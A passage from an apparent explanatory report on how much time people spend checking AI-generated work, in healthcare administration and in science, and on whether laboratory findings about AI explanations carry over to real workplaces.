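Suppose a report takes 20 minutes to write and an AI drafts it almost at once. If the draft takes eight minutes to check, and one draft in four needs 12 minutes of repairs, the AI saves an average of 20 − 8 − 3 = 9 minutes per report. If checking takes 18 minutes because the writer has to go back to the original documents, using the AI takes a minute longer on average than writing the report unaided. A writer who skips the check saves the full 20 minutes but sends out every error in the draft.

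Reviewing AI output is already common in healthcare administration. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 11 studies of such work, and in all of them a person had to review and approve what the AI produced, such as suggested billing codes or draft notes. In one study, specialists treated the AI's codes as a "rough draft" that they checked and corrected. Only three of the 11 studies measured time objectively. The review also describes AI tools whose frequent false alarms gave clinicians more to check.

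The best figures on time spent checking AI output come from scientists. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 of them for a project by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. If the scientists didn't subtract checking time when they estimated their savings, the net gain is smaller than they reported.

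These are the scientists' own estimates, and METR's results show how wrong such estimates can be. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which, as Hall points out, may have attracted frequent AI users. The survey did not measure the accuracy of the scientists' work or the effect of any explanations the AI gave.

Scientists can also pass the extra work on to a later stage. In the survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. If a laboratory can test only 10 hypotheses a month and AI raises the number it produces from 10 to 15, the backlog grows by five a month. The laboratory benefits only if the new hypotheses are better or it gets better at choosing among them. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) asked Codreanu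 about the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, and Codreanu said the researchers hadn't examined it.

An example from Google DeepMind shows why checking an AI's hypothesis can take much longer than producing it. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, he described the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist, which had no access to the team's unpublished result. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first was the one his team had reached. Penadés could recognise it as correct because the team had already done the work. A laboratory that had only the list would have had to test the first hypothesis, and perhaps some of the others.

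Checking therefore takes much more work in some fields than in others. A computer can check every step of a suitably written mathematical proof, but biologists may have to make a protein and test it in living cells to check a prediction about it. Gamble notes that health and life scientists reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request called for more scientific expertise. This fits the view that people check when they expect it to be worth the effort, although difficult requests may also need more revision. The messages can't show how often scientists checked an answer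 elsewhere, for instance by running an experiment.

### What carries over from the laboratory

These workplace studies compare people with and without AI, compare different AI models, or observe people who already use AI. None of them compares the same advice with and without an explanation. The Swedish trial is therefore not evidence that explanations help, and the slowdown among METR's developers is not evidence that explanations do harm.

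Healthcare researchers have studied explanations more often, but many of their studies took place in controlled settings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features made the AI's results easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. Some studies reported both. Senoner and colleagues' heat-map experiments were closer to ordinary work than most, but they tested factory workers and radiologists only briefly, on cases the researchers had selected.

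Laboratory results are more likely to hold at work when they depend on something both settings share, such as a way to check the AI's output. People in the trivia experiment did better with sources, and the hotline workers, who had the family's records, were less likely to follow wrong scores. People in the maze experiments caught more errors when they could follow a highlighted path, and the lung radiologists could inspect each circled spot on the scan. The workplace evidence is weaker because the studies didn't randomly remove the records or the circles, but it is consistent with the laboratory results.

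The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. Laboratory researchers often make the AI wrong in a quarter to a half of cases to collect enough errors to study. In the Swedish trial, fewer than one woman in 100 had a cancer that screening found or missed. A radiologist there will seldom come across a missed cancer, and may not learn about it until two years later. People in the laboratory see a mistake every few minutes and sometimes hear about it immediately, which probably makes them more alert, but they often have no records, colleagues or professional responsibility to help them catch it. People in an experiment could therefore catch errors more or less often than people in a particular workplace would.

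The kind of decision matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on people following wrong advice has mostly concerned diagnosis and machine monitoring, where someone could in principle establish the right answer at the time. Research on people rejecting good advice has mostly concerned predictions that nobody can check when making the decision, such as whether a student will do well or a defendant will be arrested again. An experiment on reading X-rays may therefore be a poor guide to how a judge or a child-welfare worker will use a risk score, particularly because they also have to consider things the score doesn't measure.

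Short experiments also miss changes in habit. In METR's second experiment, one developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Over months, people may learn which of an AI's answers to doubt, or they may get out of practice at the work needed to check them. If they get out of practice, comparing their work with and without AI would overstate how much AI helps, because they would have become slower without it. To find out whether explanations help its radiologists, a hospital would have to show explanations to some radiologists and not to others for many months, and record how long they took to read each scan and what the patients turned out to have.
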